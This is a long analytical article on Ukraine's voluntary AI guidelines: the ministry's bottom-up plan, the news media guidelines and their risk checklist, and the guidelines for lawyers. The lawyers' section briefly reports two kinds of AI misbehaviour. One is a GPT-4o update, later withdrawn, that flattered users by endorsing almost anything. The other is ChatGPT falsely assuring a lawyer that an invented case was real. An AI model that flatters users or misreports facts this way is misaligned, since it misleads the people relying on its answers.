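# Ukraine's voluntary guidelines on responsible AI use from Mykhailo Fedorov's digital ministry

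## The bottom-up approach and what "voluntary" means

As of December 2026, Ukraine has guidelines on artificial intelligence but no law specifically about it. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra in Ukrainian) began issuing the guidelines in January 2024. Most are written for a particular group, such as journalists, lawyers or university staff, and explain how to use AI responsibly at work. The ministry calls them "recommendations", and nobody has to follow them.

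The guidelines are part of a longer plan, which the ministry calls the bottom-up approach, to give organisations voluntary tools first and introduce a binding law later. The model for that law is the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts uses of AI by risk and sets duties to match. Ukraine wants to join the EU, so it will eventually have to adopt the Act into its own law, but that doesn't settle when it should do so or what should apply until then.

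### Who led the ministry

Mykhailo Fedorov ran the ministry until January 2026. Its best-known product is Diia, the app through which Ukrainians use state services. The business newspaper Економічна правда, in *Кінець епохи Мінцифри*, says the state in effect built the ministry around Fedorov, and attributes much of its influence to his political weight and direct access to President Volodymyr Zelensky. No court will enforce the ministry's voluntary guidelines, so their influence depends in good part on the ministry's standing.

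In January 2026 Fedorov moved to the defence ministry, and his deputy Oleksandr Bornyakov became acting head of the digital ministry (Захарова, 2026, *Олександр Борняков став тимчасовим очільником Мінцифри*). Bornyakov never got the permanent job. According to Економічна правда, a campaign of criticism, some of it from members of parliament, made it harder to find the votes. In July parliament chose Oksana Ferchuk, a deputy defence minister, instead. *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live* (Chiu, 2026) called Fedorov's dismissal from the defence post in the same reshuffle a surprise. By August members of parliament were complaining that nobody had discussed Ferchuk's appointment with the responsible committee, the news site Статус reported in *Комітет Ради вимагає від уряду пояснень щодо призначення очільниці Мінцифри* (2026).

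The plan and every set of guidelines up to July 2025 date from Fedorov's time as minister. Work on the binding law began in June 2026 under Bornyakov. The October 2026 guidelines for researchers came after Ferchuk's appointment.

### The Roadmap and the White Paper

The ministry made its plan public on 6 October 2023, presenting a short outline, the Roadmap, in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). The ministry's expert committee on AI drew it up. Fedorov argued that AI is an inevitable trend, so the country needs clear rules both to develop business and to protect people's rights, as Ukrinform reported in *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap*. The Roadmap itself, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*, describes moving gradually from smaller measures to larger ones, with a law only once companies have had the tools to prepare for it. Its aims combine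 rights protection with industrial policy, including building Ukraine's brand as a digital nation in AI.

In June 2024, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine published a much fuller account, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), as a consultation version and gave readers three months to comment. The paper divides the work into two stages. The first should last two to three years, while the state provides tools and learns how to regulate. In the second, Ukraine adopts a law equivalent to the EU AI Act.

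A company that wanted to use every tool in the first stage would start with the human rights impact assessment, a set of questions used to grade an AI product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. The ministry meant to adapt this mostly from foreign work, including a method from the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. A company whose product was graded medium or high could then apply for the regulatory sandbox, where developers build or test a product while state experts check it against all the requirements the future law is likely to contain. Since it could not accept everyone, the ministry planned to consider factors such as a product's social significance and to give small firms and startups some preference. A legal advisory platform would give companies that were not admitted written recommendations, which their own lawyers or volunteers from law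 firms could put into practice. Developers could also label their systems through a web form, disclosing as much as they liked about the training data, the algorithms and the range of possible outputs.

The sandbox and the assessment are also meant to train officials. Ukraine will need an AI regulator, and the ministry wanted the regulator's future staff to work with real products before they had to regulate them.

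Guidelines have a more modest role in the plan, which is to help people who ask what to do before the law arrives. The ministry acknowledged in the White Paper that they cannot replace binding rules, but said it had no better tool for the time being. It also expected guidelines to remain useful once a law exists, because somebody will still have to explain what the law's general principles require of a hospital or a newsroom, and updated guidelines could do that.

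The ministry placed voluntary codes of conduct between advice and law. Companies sign these codes and then keep to them for the sake of their reputation. The ministry offered to draft codes on request and suggested checking compliance through periodic voluntary reports or quarterly meetings of signatories. Fourteen companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and the ride-hailing firm Uklon, took up the idea of self-regulation and founded what the news site Главком calls Ukraine's first organisation for the ethical use of AI (*Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель*, 2026).

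None of this applies to the military. Fedorov wrote in the foreword to the White Paper that the defence sector stays unregulated because Ukraine needs more innovation there to fight the enemy. The longer argument is that if Ukraine restricts its military AI by national law, Russia will not do the same, and Ukraine will be worse off. The ministry would accept limits under international humanitarian law, with a working mechanism to check that states comply.

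### The guidelines in date order

The ministry drafts guidelines together with other state bodies and non-governmental organisations. The main ones are:

- January 2024: the news media. This was the first set for a single sector.
- February 2024: human rights, a subject that cuts across sectors.
- August 2024: advertising.
- November 2024: intellectual property. The ministry's view in the White Paper was that copyright law, and not a future AI law, should settle who owns a work that AI has made.
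- March 2025: civil servants.
- April 2025: universities.
- June 2025: developers, the readers on this list who build AI systems and don't only use them.
- July 2025: lawyers.
- October 2026: researchers. The government announced these under the headline *Штучний інтелект ніколи не стане співавтором*, meaning that AI will never become a co-author.

There is also a text for school teachers, published as a draft. The list is probably incomplete, as Главком reported that the ministry counted 11 documents in June 2026, before the researchers' guidelines existed. One of the missing documents may well be a text on AI and personal data, which the ministry wrote with the office of the Ombudsman, parliament's human rights commissioner.

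Foreign donors have paid for much of the surrounding work. The US Agency for International Development and the British government's aid programme supported the White Paper. Britain also funded the ministry's AI website through a project that the Eurasia Foundation runs, as the ministry acknowledges on the site's *Regulation* page.

Several terms recur across the guidelines. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, audio or video. A hallucination is false or invented output that such a system presents as fact. Human oversight means that a named person checks the output and is responsible for it. Several of the guidelines also share an annex, the risk checklist, which is used to grade an AI tool and its output from unacceptable to low risk. A red flag is a checklist item that signals unacceptable or high risk.

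### What "voluntary" means in law

A person who ignores the guidelines faces no sanction. The ministry has no power to impose one, and it concedes in the White Paper that without a law it cannot even require companies to report on what they do. The White Paper has no legal force either. According to a disclaimer on its opening pages, it is not a public policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making.

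Some of what the guidelines contain is not voluntary. They also restate existing laws, which remain binding even though the document is advisory. The ministry itself makes this point about data protection. Ukrainian law already gives people a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them, and everyone must respect that right even without an AI law.

Suppose a bank uses software that cancels customers' loan agreements with no human involved. The ministry would like the developer to label that software and disclose how it works, but labelling is voluntary, so the developer faces no consequences for not filling in the form. However, a customer whose agreement the software cancelled can invoke the data protection law against the bank, and the bank cannot defend itself by saying that Ukraine has only issued recommendations on AI. Readers of the guidelines therefore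 need to check whether a statute backs each piece of advice.

### The case for voluntary rules first

The ministry gave several reasons for not legislating at once, and they are not equally good.

One reason is that nobody yet knew how to write the law. Lawmakers who regulated online shopping could borrow from long experience with ordinary trade, and data protection rules developed alongside paper files and card catalogues. Today's AI had no such precedent, so in the White Paper the ministry proposed to "learn from other people's mistakes". That has proved sensible, because the EU has since agreed to postpone the AI Act's restrictions on high-risk AI until December 2027, as Економічна правда reported in *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують*. If Ukraine had copied the Act in 2024, it would now be revising its own law. Two Kyiv lawyers, Kozhukhar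 and Petrenko (2026), call the bottom-up approach pragmatic in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, partly because of the uncertainty around the EU Act.

Another reason is the cost of a regulator. An AI law needs one that can quickly order a company to stop a harmful practice, and that requires staff, expertise and a founding statute. The ministry noted that Britain planned to spend £10 million just to strengthen its existing regulators for AI, and judged that Ukraine could not afford even a proportionate sum during the war. Without a regulator, the state would be unable to track down most offenders, so the fines would mostly go unenforced.

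Another argument is that early and heavy duties would burden companies, slow innovation and leave Ukraine behind technologically. The ministry thought that companies with time to prepare would put more compliant products on the market, and that this would protect people better than a hasty law. That may be true of firms that sell into the EU and have to comply anyway, but it is much less obvious for a company with only Ukrainian customers and no wish to prepare.

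The argument from money also counts against the guidelines. The ministry holds that a ban which people can enforce only by going to court does not work in the digital world, because violations recur faster than courts act. If so, advice that no one can enforce should work even less well. The ministry's closest reply is its admission that it has no better tool. That guidelines are better than nothing is a fair reason to issue them, but a weak reason to rely on them for long.

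EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova at a meeting in April 2024, which the ministry describes in the White Paper, that they did not want Ukraine to leave AI unregulated until accession and then let the Act apply overnight. They wanted a supervisory body to be already working by then and to have some experience. They also would not accept the Council of Europe's AI convention as a substitute for the Act. The ministry answered that the EU had set no dates for particular provisions, so Ukraine could bring them in gradually. Delay was not especially popular in Ukraine either. In a survey by the pollster Kantar, 45% of Ukrainians wanted an AI law, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided.

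Other critics object more to the EU rules themselves than to the pace of adopting them. An expert quoted by Статус in *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026) argues that the EU wrote its rules for peacetime and that they do not address the challenges of war. *Цифровий суверенітет*, published in Дзеркало тижня, presents the argument that borrowing European rules is not enough, because a country without its own technologies, platforms and legislation has no digital sovereignty. The exclusion of defence partly answers the first objection. The ministry would presumably reply to the second that the choice is no longer open. It wrote in 2024 that it saw no moral right to obstruct EU membership in order to give one part of the digital economy an advantage.

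Two Ukrainian digital rights groups, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, agreed in principle to act as "trusted flaggers" under the plan. They would receive complaints about AI-related rights violations on the big platforms and pass the valid ones on for priority treatment. The ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google could cover about 84% of possible violations. But 84% is those companies' share of the generative AI market, and there is no reason to think that violations follow market share so closely, since a small firm's hiring tool may do more damage than a popular chatbot.

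### Copying the EU, or not

In 2024 the ministry argued on commercial grounds that Ukrainian law should stay close to the EU's AI Act. Of 219 AI companies in a survey it cited, 125 had their headquarters abroad, and 34 built joint products or components for other firms' AI. Such companies will meet EU requirements whatever Ukraine does, because Europe is too big a market to skip and running two versions of a product costs more than building one to the stricter standard. A separate Ukrainian rulebook would only add to their work. The ministry was open to adopting the EU text in portions and sketched a timeline to 2027, but it warned against provisions that contradict the Act and against mixing in other countries' rules.

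Fedorov sounded different a year later, on 18 June 2025, when he said that Ukraine would find it difficult to regulate AI as the EU does because it lacked the kind of developed AI market that requires strict rules (NV, *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules*, 2025). But he accepted that businesses need some legal framework and said that a coming AI strategy would address this.

The two positions are partly compatible, since Ukraine can decline to copy a law wholesale and still adopt an equivalent in stages. But the White Paper treats the character of the Ukrainian market as a reason to match the EU, while Fedorov's remarks treat it as a reason not to. The ministry then followed the White Paper. In July 2025, a month after the speech, it began a project with European Commission support to align Ukraine's approach with the EU Act, and the first workshops in October drew more than 150 participants,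 as the ministry reported in *AI regulation* (2025).

### The turn to a binding law

The ministry has also changed its timetable for drafting a law. In June 2024 it proposed to start as soon as the EU had adopted its Act. Later it planned to begin only in 2027, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry*. In June 2026, with Bornyakov in charge, a working group on AI regulation held its first meeting, and the ministry announced a law for the same year.

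Its stated reason was that Ukraine had successfully completed the stage of preparation and self-regulation and was ready for clear legal rules. As evidence it cited the 11 sets of guidelines, the companies' ethics organisation, a new edition of its glossary of AI terms, and the sandbox, which had received 90 applications in a year and finished checking 15 products. One in six applicants had therefore completed the sandbox's checks, but the figures, relayed by Главком, do not show whether those products became safer or whether people who read the guidelines changed their habits.

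Accounts of the working group differ. *Штучний інтелект в Україні підпорядкують закону* (2026) reports that it has more than 100 participants and sits under a parliamentary committee, while dev.ua, in *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*, reports that it meets at the ministry. The goal is also unclear. Главком wrote both that the ministry planned to adopt the law by the end of 2026 and that the group would develop it during the year, but a finished draft would still be far from a vote in parliament. Not everyone at the ministry was keen to regulate. That same month Roman Kyslyi, the new head of its AI centre, explained in an interview with Шевченко (2026), *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, why Ukraine cannot risk being cautious in developing AI.

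Medicine may get binding rules separately. ЮРЛІГА reported in *Використання ШІ в медицині планують врегулювати на законодавчому рівні* that the health ministry has proposed stricter requirements for riskier medical AI systems and a ban on those whose risk is unacceptable. The proposal applies the EU Act's basic design to medicine alone.

There seems to have been no report of a bill for the general law in parliament by early December 2026, less than a month before the ministry's own deadline. Meanwhile, Економічна правда's *Штучний інтелект* advised companies on how to protect themselves and their data until a law appeared.

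## Guidelines for the news media

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation began its series with the *Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the News Media*, published on 24 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation. A 2025 entry under the same title in the OECD's database of AI policies lists the responsible bodies as the digital ministry, the culture ministry and the National Council of Television and Radio Broadcasting, which regulates broadcasters. The guidelines are for anyone in the news business who uses AI, whether to generate a picture, transcribe an interview, moderate readers' comments or draft a standard contract.

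### What came from the Council of Europe

Much of the text adapts the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism* (2024), which a Council steering committee had adopted on 30 November 2023, less than eight weeks earlier. Both documents start from the idea that adopting AI is an editorial decision. Olena Andriienko, a lawyer on the ministry's expert committee on AI, writes in *Правові орієнтири при використанні штучного інтелекту* that a newsroom should first ask how AI will help it carry out its mission.

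The Council of Europe also addressed AI suppliers, online platforms and governments. The ministry kept the advice to news organisations and dropped nearly everything else, including the parts that would help small outlets most. The Council wanted governments to support AI development in local media and to promote standard contract clauses that would give small newsrooms some bargaining power against technology companies. It also wanted suppliers to give newsrooms enough information for a risk assessment. The ministry tells editors to do the assessment but doesn't tell suppliers to provide the information.

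One piece of the Council's advice changed meaning in the ministry's English version. The Council warned that new AI roles should not come at the expense of basic AI skills among the rest of the staff. The phrase in the Ukrainian original can mean either "at the expense of" or "by means of", and the English version uses the second meaning, so it says that a newsroom should not create AI roles solely by teaching its staff basic skills. The culture ministry's translation of the Council's text has the same error.

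### The ten principles

The ministry's ten principles supplement the Ukrainian journalists' code of ethics, which already covers matters such as accuracy, independence and the confidentiality of sources. Some apply before a newsroom starts using an AI tool. Editors should consider carefully before adopting it, confirm that they have the legal right to use it and publish its output, and assess its legal and technical risks. They should repeat the risk assessment for as long as they use the tool.

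Other principles concern the audience. Transparency means explaining how and why the outlet uses AI, and understanding which sources the AI draws on. The ministry lists audience awareness as a separate principle, under which an outlet should tell people about its use of AI without waiting to be asked, and should keep authentic and generated material clearly apart. Diversity means that readers with a personalised news feed still get varied content, and that the system does not discriminate. Confidentiality means that journalists must not let personal or secret information leak through the tools they use.

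The guidelines also include human oversight and accountability as separate principles. Under the last principle, adaptability, newsrooms should keep revising their rules as the technology and the law change.

### What to label and what not to publish

The ministry calls clear labelling critical. It suggests watermarks or a caption such as "Material generated using artificial intelligence", and encourages outlets to add a website sidebar explaining which systems they use and why. It wants a notice whenever AI affects how an outlet collects, produces, processes or distributes its material. The Council of Europe asked for disclosure only where AI might meaningfully affect people's rights or their understanding of the result. The Council's rule is better, because under the Ukrainian one an outlet that transcribes its interviews with AI would have to label almost everything, and readers would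 soon stop noticing the labels.

Under the guidelines, journalists should also check material from elsewhere for synthetic content by tracing the original source, running a reverse image search, comparing reports from trusted outlets and using detection software. They should treat unlabelled synthetic content as misleading and not use anything whose authenticity they doubt. The detection tools the ministry names date from January 2024. Image and video generators have improved a great deal since, so tracing the source is probably more dependable than detection software.

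An outlet may use AI to generate pictures that illustrate an article about culture, model a situation or explain a theory. In news and news analysis, however, the ministry advises against any AI content that imitates footage of the real world or of real people. It also tells newsrooms not to use generative AI to add or remove elements in authentic photographs, video or audio, unless the change is necessary to secure human rights, protect other people's rights or comply with the law. Under these exceptions, an editor could presumably replace the face of a witness in occupied territory to protect them.

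Outlets that personalise the news should remind readers regularly that they are doing so, explain how it works and let them switch it off. They should not use personalisation to spread covert election campaigning.

The ministry also advises newsrooms to avoid AI systems that come from the aggressor state, meaning Russia, or that its citizens have developed. Read literally, the part about citizens is very broad and covers a Californian product whose developers include Russian emigrants, even ones who left because they opposed the war. The risk checklist in the annex uses a narrower test based on companies, owners and servers.

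### How the risk checklist works

Editors go through the first part of the checklist when they choose a tool and the second part each time they want to publish something the tool has made. The ministry uses four grades:

- **Unacceptable:** a single such risk rules out the tool or the output.
- **High:** several such risks together either rule it out or make losses very likely.
- **Medium:** losses are moderately likely, but should not damage the outlet in the long term.
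- **Low:** losses are unlikely.

The ministry treats unacceptable and high risks as red flags and puts medium and low risks under "pay attention", meaning that editors need to make an informed decision. The losses in these definitions are the outlet's own financial, organisational and reputational ones. Harm to a misled reader therefore counts only if it leads to losses for the outlet, which is an odd measure for guidelines on responsible journalism.

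The editors begin by reading the developer's terms of use. They then work through eight headings:

1. **Jurisdiction.** The editors look up where the developer is registered, who owns it, where it operates and keeps its servers, and which law and court govern the contract. Russia, Iran or North Korea in any answer is an unacceptable risk. A country with a poor human rights record is a high risk, and so is a sanctioned owner or a developer that cooperates with any of those three governments. Any other country outside Ukraine and the EU is a medium risk.
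2. **Payment.** They compare prices and look for hidden costs. They also check whether they can pay in hryvnia, because martial law makes payments in foreign currency difficult. These risks are medium to low.
3. **Intellectual property.** It is a red flag if the outlet cannot use the output in its work, cannot pass on the rights when it plans to, or has no guarantee from the developer that the output infringes nobody's rights.
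4. **Privacy.** The red flags mostly concern personal or confidential data in prompts, the instructions that a user types in. The editors ask whether they can delete such data, where the developer stores it and who else can see it.
5. **Skills and equipment.** They estimate the training time and the cost of extra hardware, and check whether they could move their data to another supplier. The grades run from high to low.
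6. **Human oversight.** They name the person who will review the output and put that duty in writing. All the questions here are red flags.
7. **Responsible development.** They ask whether the developer designed the system for journalism and for the Ukrainian language. These risks are medium to low.
8. **Accountability.** They establish what the developer is liable for and what legal help it offers if a third party complains. These are red flags too.

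Many of the questions come almost word for word from a procurement checklist that the Council of Europe attached to its own guidelines. The Council meant the checklist to start a discussion about fair contracts, and did not include grades or a list of countries. The ministry turned some of the questions into red flags without rewording them, which sometimes makes them hard to apply. For example, "Who is responsible for what" is a sensible question for a supplier, but the ministry does not explain which answer would be a red flag. It also left out the Council's questions about bias in the training data and how the developer tested the model.

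Four of the six headings in the second part contain red flags. It is a red flag if the responsible person has not reviewed the content, or if the content comes from a tool that the newsroom has not authorised through the first part. The other red flags concern privacy and intellectual property, such as a licence that does not allow commercial use. The reliability and transparency headings contain only "pay attention" items, although the ministry grades their risks as high to medium. An editor who has not verified the facts in a generated text, or has not labelled it, therefore does not trigger a red flag.

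Some of the red flags are reversed. The ministry counts "no" as the dangerous answer to all the intellectual property and privacy questions in this part, including whether the content resembles a protected trademark and whether it contains trade secrets. "No" is the safe answer to both, so a literal-minded editor would reject a picture with neither problem. The Ukrainian original has the same mistake. The English translation adds another by applying the privacy flags for tools to personal data "in the industrial sector", where the Ukrainian text has "in prompts".

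The ministry warns that a low-risk tool does not guarantee low-risk output, and the Ukrainian text requires a human to assess every item before publication. This is because the first part mostly tests a company and its contract, while the risk of publishing a picture depends on what the journalist asked for and where it will appear. With the same generator, under the same contract, a journalist can make a harmless drawing for an article about insomnia or a convincing photograph of a minister taking a bribe.

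### A newsroom chooses an image generator

A newsroom in Kyiv might want to use an American image generator to illustrate its feature articles. The developer, its servers and the court that would hear any dispute are all in the United States. The natural reading of the guidelines is that this jurisdiction poses a medium risk, provided the company has no sanctioned owners and does not work with the Russian, Iranian or North Korean government. An editor could argue for a high risk, since the ministry does not name the human rights index it has in mind and the Council of Europe considers American data protection weaker than Europe's.

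Suppose also that the generator is Adobe's Firefly. In *Gen AI and Journalism*, which they illustrated with Firefly, Attard, Davis and colleagues (2025) report that Adobe says it trained the model on its own stock images, openly licensed work and material whose copyright has expired. That is a reassuring answer to the "pay attention" question about rights in the training data. The red flag concerns the output, and good training data cannot settle it, because a user can still ask for a picture with somebody's logo in it. The editor has to find an explicit guarantee in the contract for the plan the newsroom is buying.

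Taken literally, this test would probably exclude many common tools, because software companies often sell their cheaper plans without such a guarantee. The ministry grades a missing guarantee as anything from "high" to "unacceptable" and does not explain how to choose. If the editor picks "unacceptable", the newsroom cannot use the tool, but with "high" it can keep the tool unless there are several other problems. The ministry probably did not mean to ban the best-known products, since it lists ChatGPT, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples of generative AI without any warning.

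The privacy flags are easier to avoid because they apply only if the newsroom puts personal data into prompts and the developer does not protect it properly. Andriienko writes that most AI systems do not let users delete what they have entered, so a prompt with a real person's details would immediately be a problem. Andriienko advises keeping such data out of prompts altogether. A journalist's request for "a tired person at a window", for example, contains no personal data.

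Suppose a newsroom authorises an image generator and appoints a reviewer, and a journalist then uses it to make a realistic picture of a missile strike that no photographer reached. The ministry's main text clearly advises against publishing the picture as news, even with a label. In the annex's checklist, though, the only relevant item is a "pay attention" question about whether the content suits its context. A reviewer who works from the annex alone could well approve the picture.

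### What newsrooms have done

Some outlets have added the ministry's advice to their own rules. Online.ua's *Responsible AI Usage Policy* cites the ministry and repeats eight of its ten principles almost word for word. It omits adaptability and, more importantly, accountability. The site's editors say that they use AI to transcribe video, edit headlines, rewrite short passages and write search keywords, and that an editor checks the transcripts. This is useful to readers, but the policy does not name the tools the newsroom has authorised or mention the risk checklist.

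Ukrainian journalists also had AI rules before the ministry wrote any. The Commission on Journalistic Ethics (2023), a self-regulatory body that hears complaints against the media, published its own in autumn 2023, and the ministry cites them as an example of self-regulation. The commission's rules on images are stricter than the ministry's. It advises against illustrating current news with AI-generated pictures, even with a disclaimer, while the ministry objects only to those that imitate real footage or real people. The commission also considers it unacceptable for an outlet to publish AI material automatically, without checking or editing it, and discourages headlines such as "What ChatGPT thinks about…" because they present a chatbot as an authority.

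There seems to be no public case of the commission ruling against an outlet for breaking its AI rules, or of the ministry or the broadcasting regulator responding to a breach of the guidelines. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has broken them.

The best figures on AI use come from *Most news outlets only used AI as an ancillary tool in 2025*, a survey of 193 journalists and editors by the Institute of Mass Information (IMI), a Ukrainian media organisation. The survey ran from 8 December 2025 to 5 January 2026.

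| Use of AI in the newsroom | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very active, including to generate content | 13% |
| Moderate, mostly for supporting tasks | 56% |
| Minimal, by individual employees | 20% |
| None | 9% |
| None yet, but planned | 2% |

IMI gives a margin of error of up to 5%, but for a random sample of 193 people it would normally be about 7 percentage points. The institute also presents the answers as shares of news outlets, although it surveyed individuals, several of whom may work in the same newsroom. In an earlier IMI survey in July 2024, 22% of respondents said their newsroom regularly used at least one AI tool, 20% did not use AI in their work, and another 16% had tried it and stopped. The questions differed, so the two surveys are only roughly comparable, but AI use has clearly grown since the guidelines appeared.

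It is harder to tell whether AI use has grown responsibly. IMI's director, Oksana Romaniuk, called the results mature and cautious. She also took the large group with little or no AI use as a sign that newsrooms lack training and policies, and perhaps fear mistakes or scandals. IMI's published results do not include the share of newsrooms with an AI policy, so this is her interpretation.

Newsrooms that turn to AI because they have too few people are unlikely to have anyone free to follow the ministry's advice, which calls for a trained reviewer, written duties and a separate risk assessment for every item. In the Institute of Mass Information's *Media professionals report generative AI use and migration to social media*, 80% of respondents named generative AI as a trend of 2025, and the institute's analysts say that outlets increasingly use it to cope with staff shortages, overwork and lack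 of money.

### Calls for binding rules

Academic criticism has mostly been about what should follow the guidelines. In *Legal Regulation of the use of Artificial Intelligence in the Media*, the Kyiv media scholars Prystupenko and Yevdokymenko (2025) welcome them as a sign of Ukraine's European course, but consider the regulation of AI in the media to be still taking shape. They want a working system for labelling AI content, risk assessment by the state, and a decision on who should regulate AI, given that a broadcasting regulator already exists and a data protection authority is planned. They also call for a ban on AI systems that run on software from Russia, Belarus, China or other countries with little freedom of speech. This goes well beyond the guidelines' checklist, which does not list Belarus or China as unacceptable. Their study analyses legal documents and does not examine how newsrooms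 apply the guidelines.

Parliament's research service goes further in *Інформаційна довідка щодо використання штучного інтелекту в медіа*, a briefing that does not represent parliament's official position. It accepts the ministry's definition of an AI system but wants to amend the law "On Media". The amendments would set special grounds, conditions and procedures for using AI in the media, and add guarantees for audiences and specific penalties. The service also proposes an ethics code with labelling rules, requirements for AI suppliers and a way for people to opt out of AI-made content.

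Penalties would give the advice some force, and requirements for suppliers would fill a gap that the ministry left when it adapted the Council of Europe's text. But special conditions for using AI would also give the state a say in how newsrooms work, including the software they write with. The research service bases its case on Ukraine's membership of the Council of Europe, but the Council takes a milder position on this point, recommending that governments encourage independent regulators or the media's self-regulatory bodies to help develop standards. Ukraine would first need to invest in these bodies. *Істотні питання політики: сектор «Медіа»*, an EU-funded report from March 2025, lists the weak capacity of regulatory and self-regulatory bodies among the media sector's main policy problems.

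## Guidelines for lawyers

The ministry published guidelines for lawyers in July 2025 under the title *Рекомендації з відповідального використання штучного інтелекту для правників*. They cover every legal profession, as well as law students, and apply to any AI system these groups use. The ministry leaves individual institutions to write narrower rules for judges, notaries, prosecutors and advocates (lawyers licensed to represent clients in court).

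Fifteen people wrote the text, including Olena Andriienko, who also advised newsrooms on the media guidelines, and Yan Bernaziuk, a judge in the Supreme Court's administrative division. The British government paid for the work through the Eurasia Foundation.

Sources differ on who issued the guidelines. The document lists the digital ministry as solely responsible for the content, while the OECD's entry for the *Guidelines on the Responsible Use of AI* (2025) names only the Ministry of Justice. A reading list at Zaporizhzhia National University credits both ministries, the State Judicial Administration and the Ukrainian Bar Association, a voluntary lawyers' organisation. The digital ministry most likely led the drafting, with the others as partners.

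The guidelines do more than acquaint lawyers with what technologies such as AI can do, which the disclaimer gives as their only purpose. The ministry also writes that a lawyer "is obliged" to check AI's factual claims, legal conclusions and quotations against primary sources.

### Keeping clients' secrets

The main rule on confidentiality is the "presumption of openness". Lawyers should assume that an outside server may store anything they type into an AI tool and that third parties may see it. They should therefore enter only information whose disclosure would have no legal or ethical consequences. They should remove names, contact details and trade secrets, and anything that would indirectly identify the client or the case.

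The hard part of anonymising a case is preventing indirect identification. In 2025 an appellant told the appeals chamber of the High Anti-Corruption Court that she was the anonymised "Person 1" in the verdict in someone else's case. She relied on ChatGPT, which had identified Person 1 from the job and the circumstances. The court did not accept a chatbot's answer as reliable information or evidence, as Bernaziuk (2025) recounts in *Правосуддя і технології з використанням штучного інтелекту*. Still, if a lawyer replaces the names with initials but leaves all the facts in place, people could still be identified. The ministry is careless about this in its own sample prompts. One calls for the facts of a divorce, the disputed property and the conflict between the spouses, without a reminder to anonymise them.

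The ministry also advises lawyers to switch off training on their data, to prefer business versions of AI tools, and to run a model on their own servers for confidential documents. Firms should decide what staff may enter and put someone in charge. If an employee enters a secret by mistake, the firm should ask the provider to delete it and tell the client what happened. The ministry warns that the request may come too late, since a developer cannot always remove information from a model already trained on it.

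Before using AI on a client's data or confidential documents, a lawyer should explain how the tool works and get the client's consent, preferably in the contract. The client should know what the lawyer uses AI for, how closely a human checks the results and how the firm protects the data. The ministry mentions a court in Manitoba, Canada, that requires lawyers to disclose whether and how they used AI in their filings, but it does not propose such a rule for Ukraine.

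The guidance is stricter about advertising. A law firm that exaggerates its use of AI, which the ministry calls "AI-washing", breaks the law on unfair competition. Firms also should not use AI to frighten people into hiring them, for example with targeted messages about losing parental rights.

### Checking the output

AI models tend to agree with the user, and the ministry treats this as a risk for lawyers, separate from hallucination. Its example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because ChatGPT had started to endorse almost anything. The ministry suggests that lawyers ask the tool to question them critically and to give at least three counterarguments to every point. This is good advice, but a model that has to produce three objections will do so even if only one is any good, and it may invent a ruling to support the other two.

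The ministry recommends five methods of verification:

1. **Cross-checking.** The lawyer compares every legal statement and quotation with official databases of legislation and court decisions, including those of the European Court of Human Rights.
2. **Reverse prompting.** The lawyer asks the AI tool to find errors in its answer or to name possible objections.
3. **Asking for sources.** The lawyer requests them in advance, then checks that each case exists and that the tool has quoted it correctly.
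4. **Other tools.** These include fact-checking services, plagiarism detectors and legal databases.
5. **No uncritical copying.** However convincing the answer, it does not go into a legal document until a lawyer has checked it.

Cross-checking matters far more than the other recommendations, because a chatbot that has invented a case can also give a false answer when asked whether the case is real. The ministry cites a New York lawyer who filed a brief full of non-existent cases in 2023. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was.

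The lawyers' guidelines use the same risk checklist as the media guidelines, with one important addition. If a lawyer lacks the skills to check an AI tool's output, the ministry now grades the risk as unacceptable, so a "yes" to that question alone rules out the tool, however good the developer's contract is. For newsrooms, it graded gaps in skills as a high risk at most. The stricter grade is right for a profession whose clients can lose their home or liberty, but lawyers have to assess their own competence, and the least competent are not the most likely to recognise that they lack the skills.

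The checklist also covers less than the ministry promises in its introduction, which describes a way to assess both the tool and each piece of content. The annex contains only the questions about the tool, so lawyers have only the five verification methods for checking the output.

### What judges may do with AI

For judges, part of the guidance restates a binding rule. A congress of judges approved the current Code of Judicial Ethics in September 2024. Under its Article 16, a judge may use AI only if the use meets four conditions:

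- it does not affect the judge's independence and impartiality;
- it does not concern the assessment of evidence;
- it does not concern the decision-making process;
- it does not break the law.

The ministry concludes that judges can still use AI for research, translation, sorting materials and preparing the form of draft documents. The limit of acceptable use is not obvious, since choosing which precedents to read already shapes a decision. This matters in practice because more than half of the judges and court staff in a survey Bernaziuk describes had tried AI tools or used them regularly, mainly to search for case law and legislation, draft documents and analyse long texts.

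The Council of Judges tried to separate permitted from forbidden uses of AI by judges in an official commentary of 2 March 2026, which Bernaziuk summarises in *ШІ у правосудді* (2026). A judge may use AI to build a chronology from the documents, find duplicates, flag unusual bank transactions or spot a number plate in a video, but must decide alone what the number plate proves. AI must not rank evidence by credibility, classify the facts legally or suggest who should win. The commentary also forbids preparing the reasoning of a judgment with AI "without control by the judge", which seems to allow it when the judge has control, though that is hard to reconcile with the ban on letting AI interpret the law.

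One criminal case had already gone to retrial after the judge ignored such limits. In July 2025 the Kyiv Court of Appeal quashed the verdict because the trial court had padded it with theoretical explanations and loose interpretations of general concepts from ChatGPT.

### Secrecy and copyright

Lawyer-client secrecy is also binding. For advocates it comes from the law on the bar, so an advocate who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot may be breaking that law as well as ignoring the ministry's advice. Whether using AI breaches secrecy depends on the product, the contract and what the lawyer types, though the ministry lists the belief that it leads to breaches among its "myths", arguing that many products meet data security requirements.

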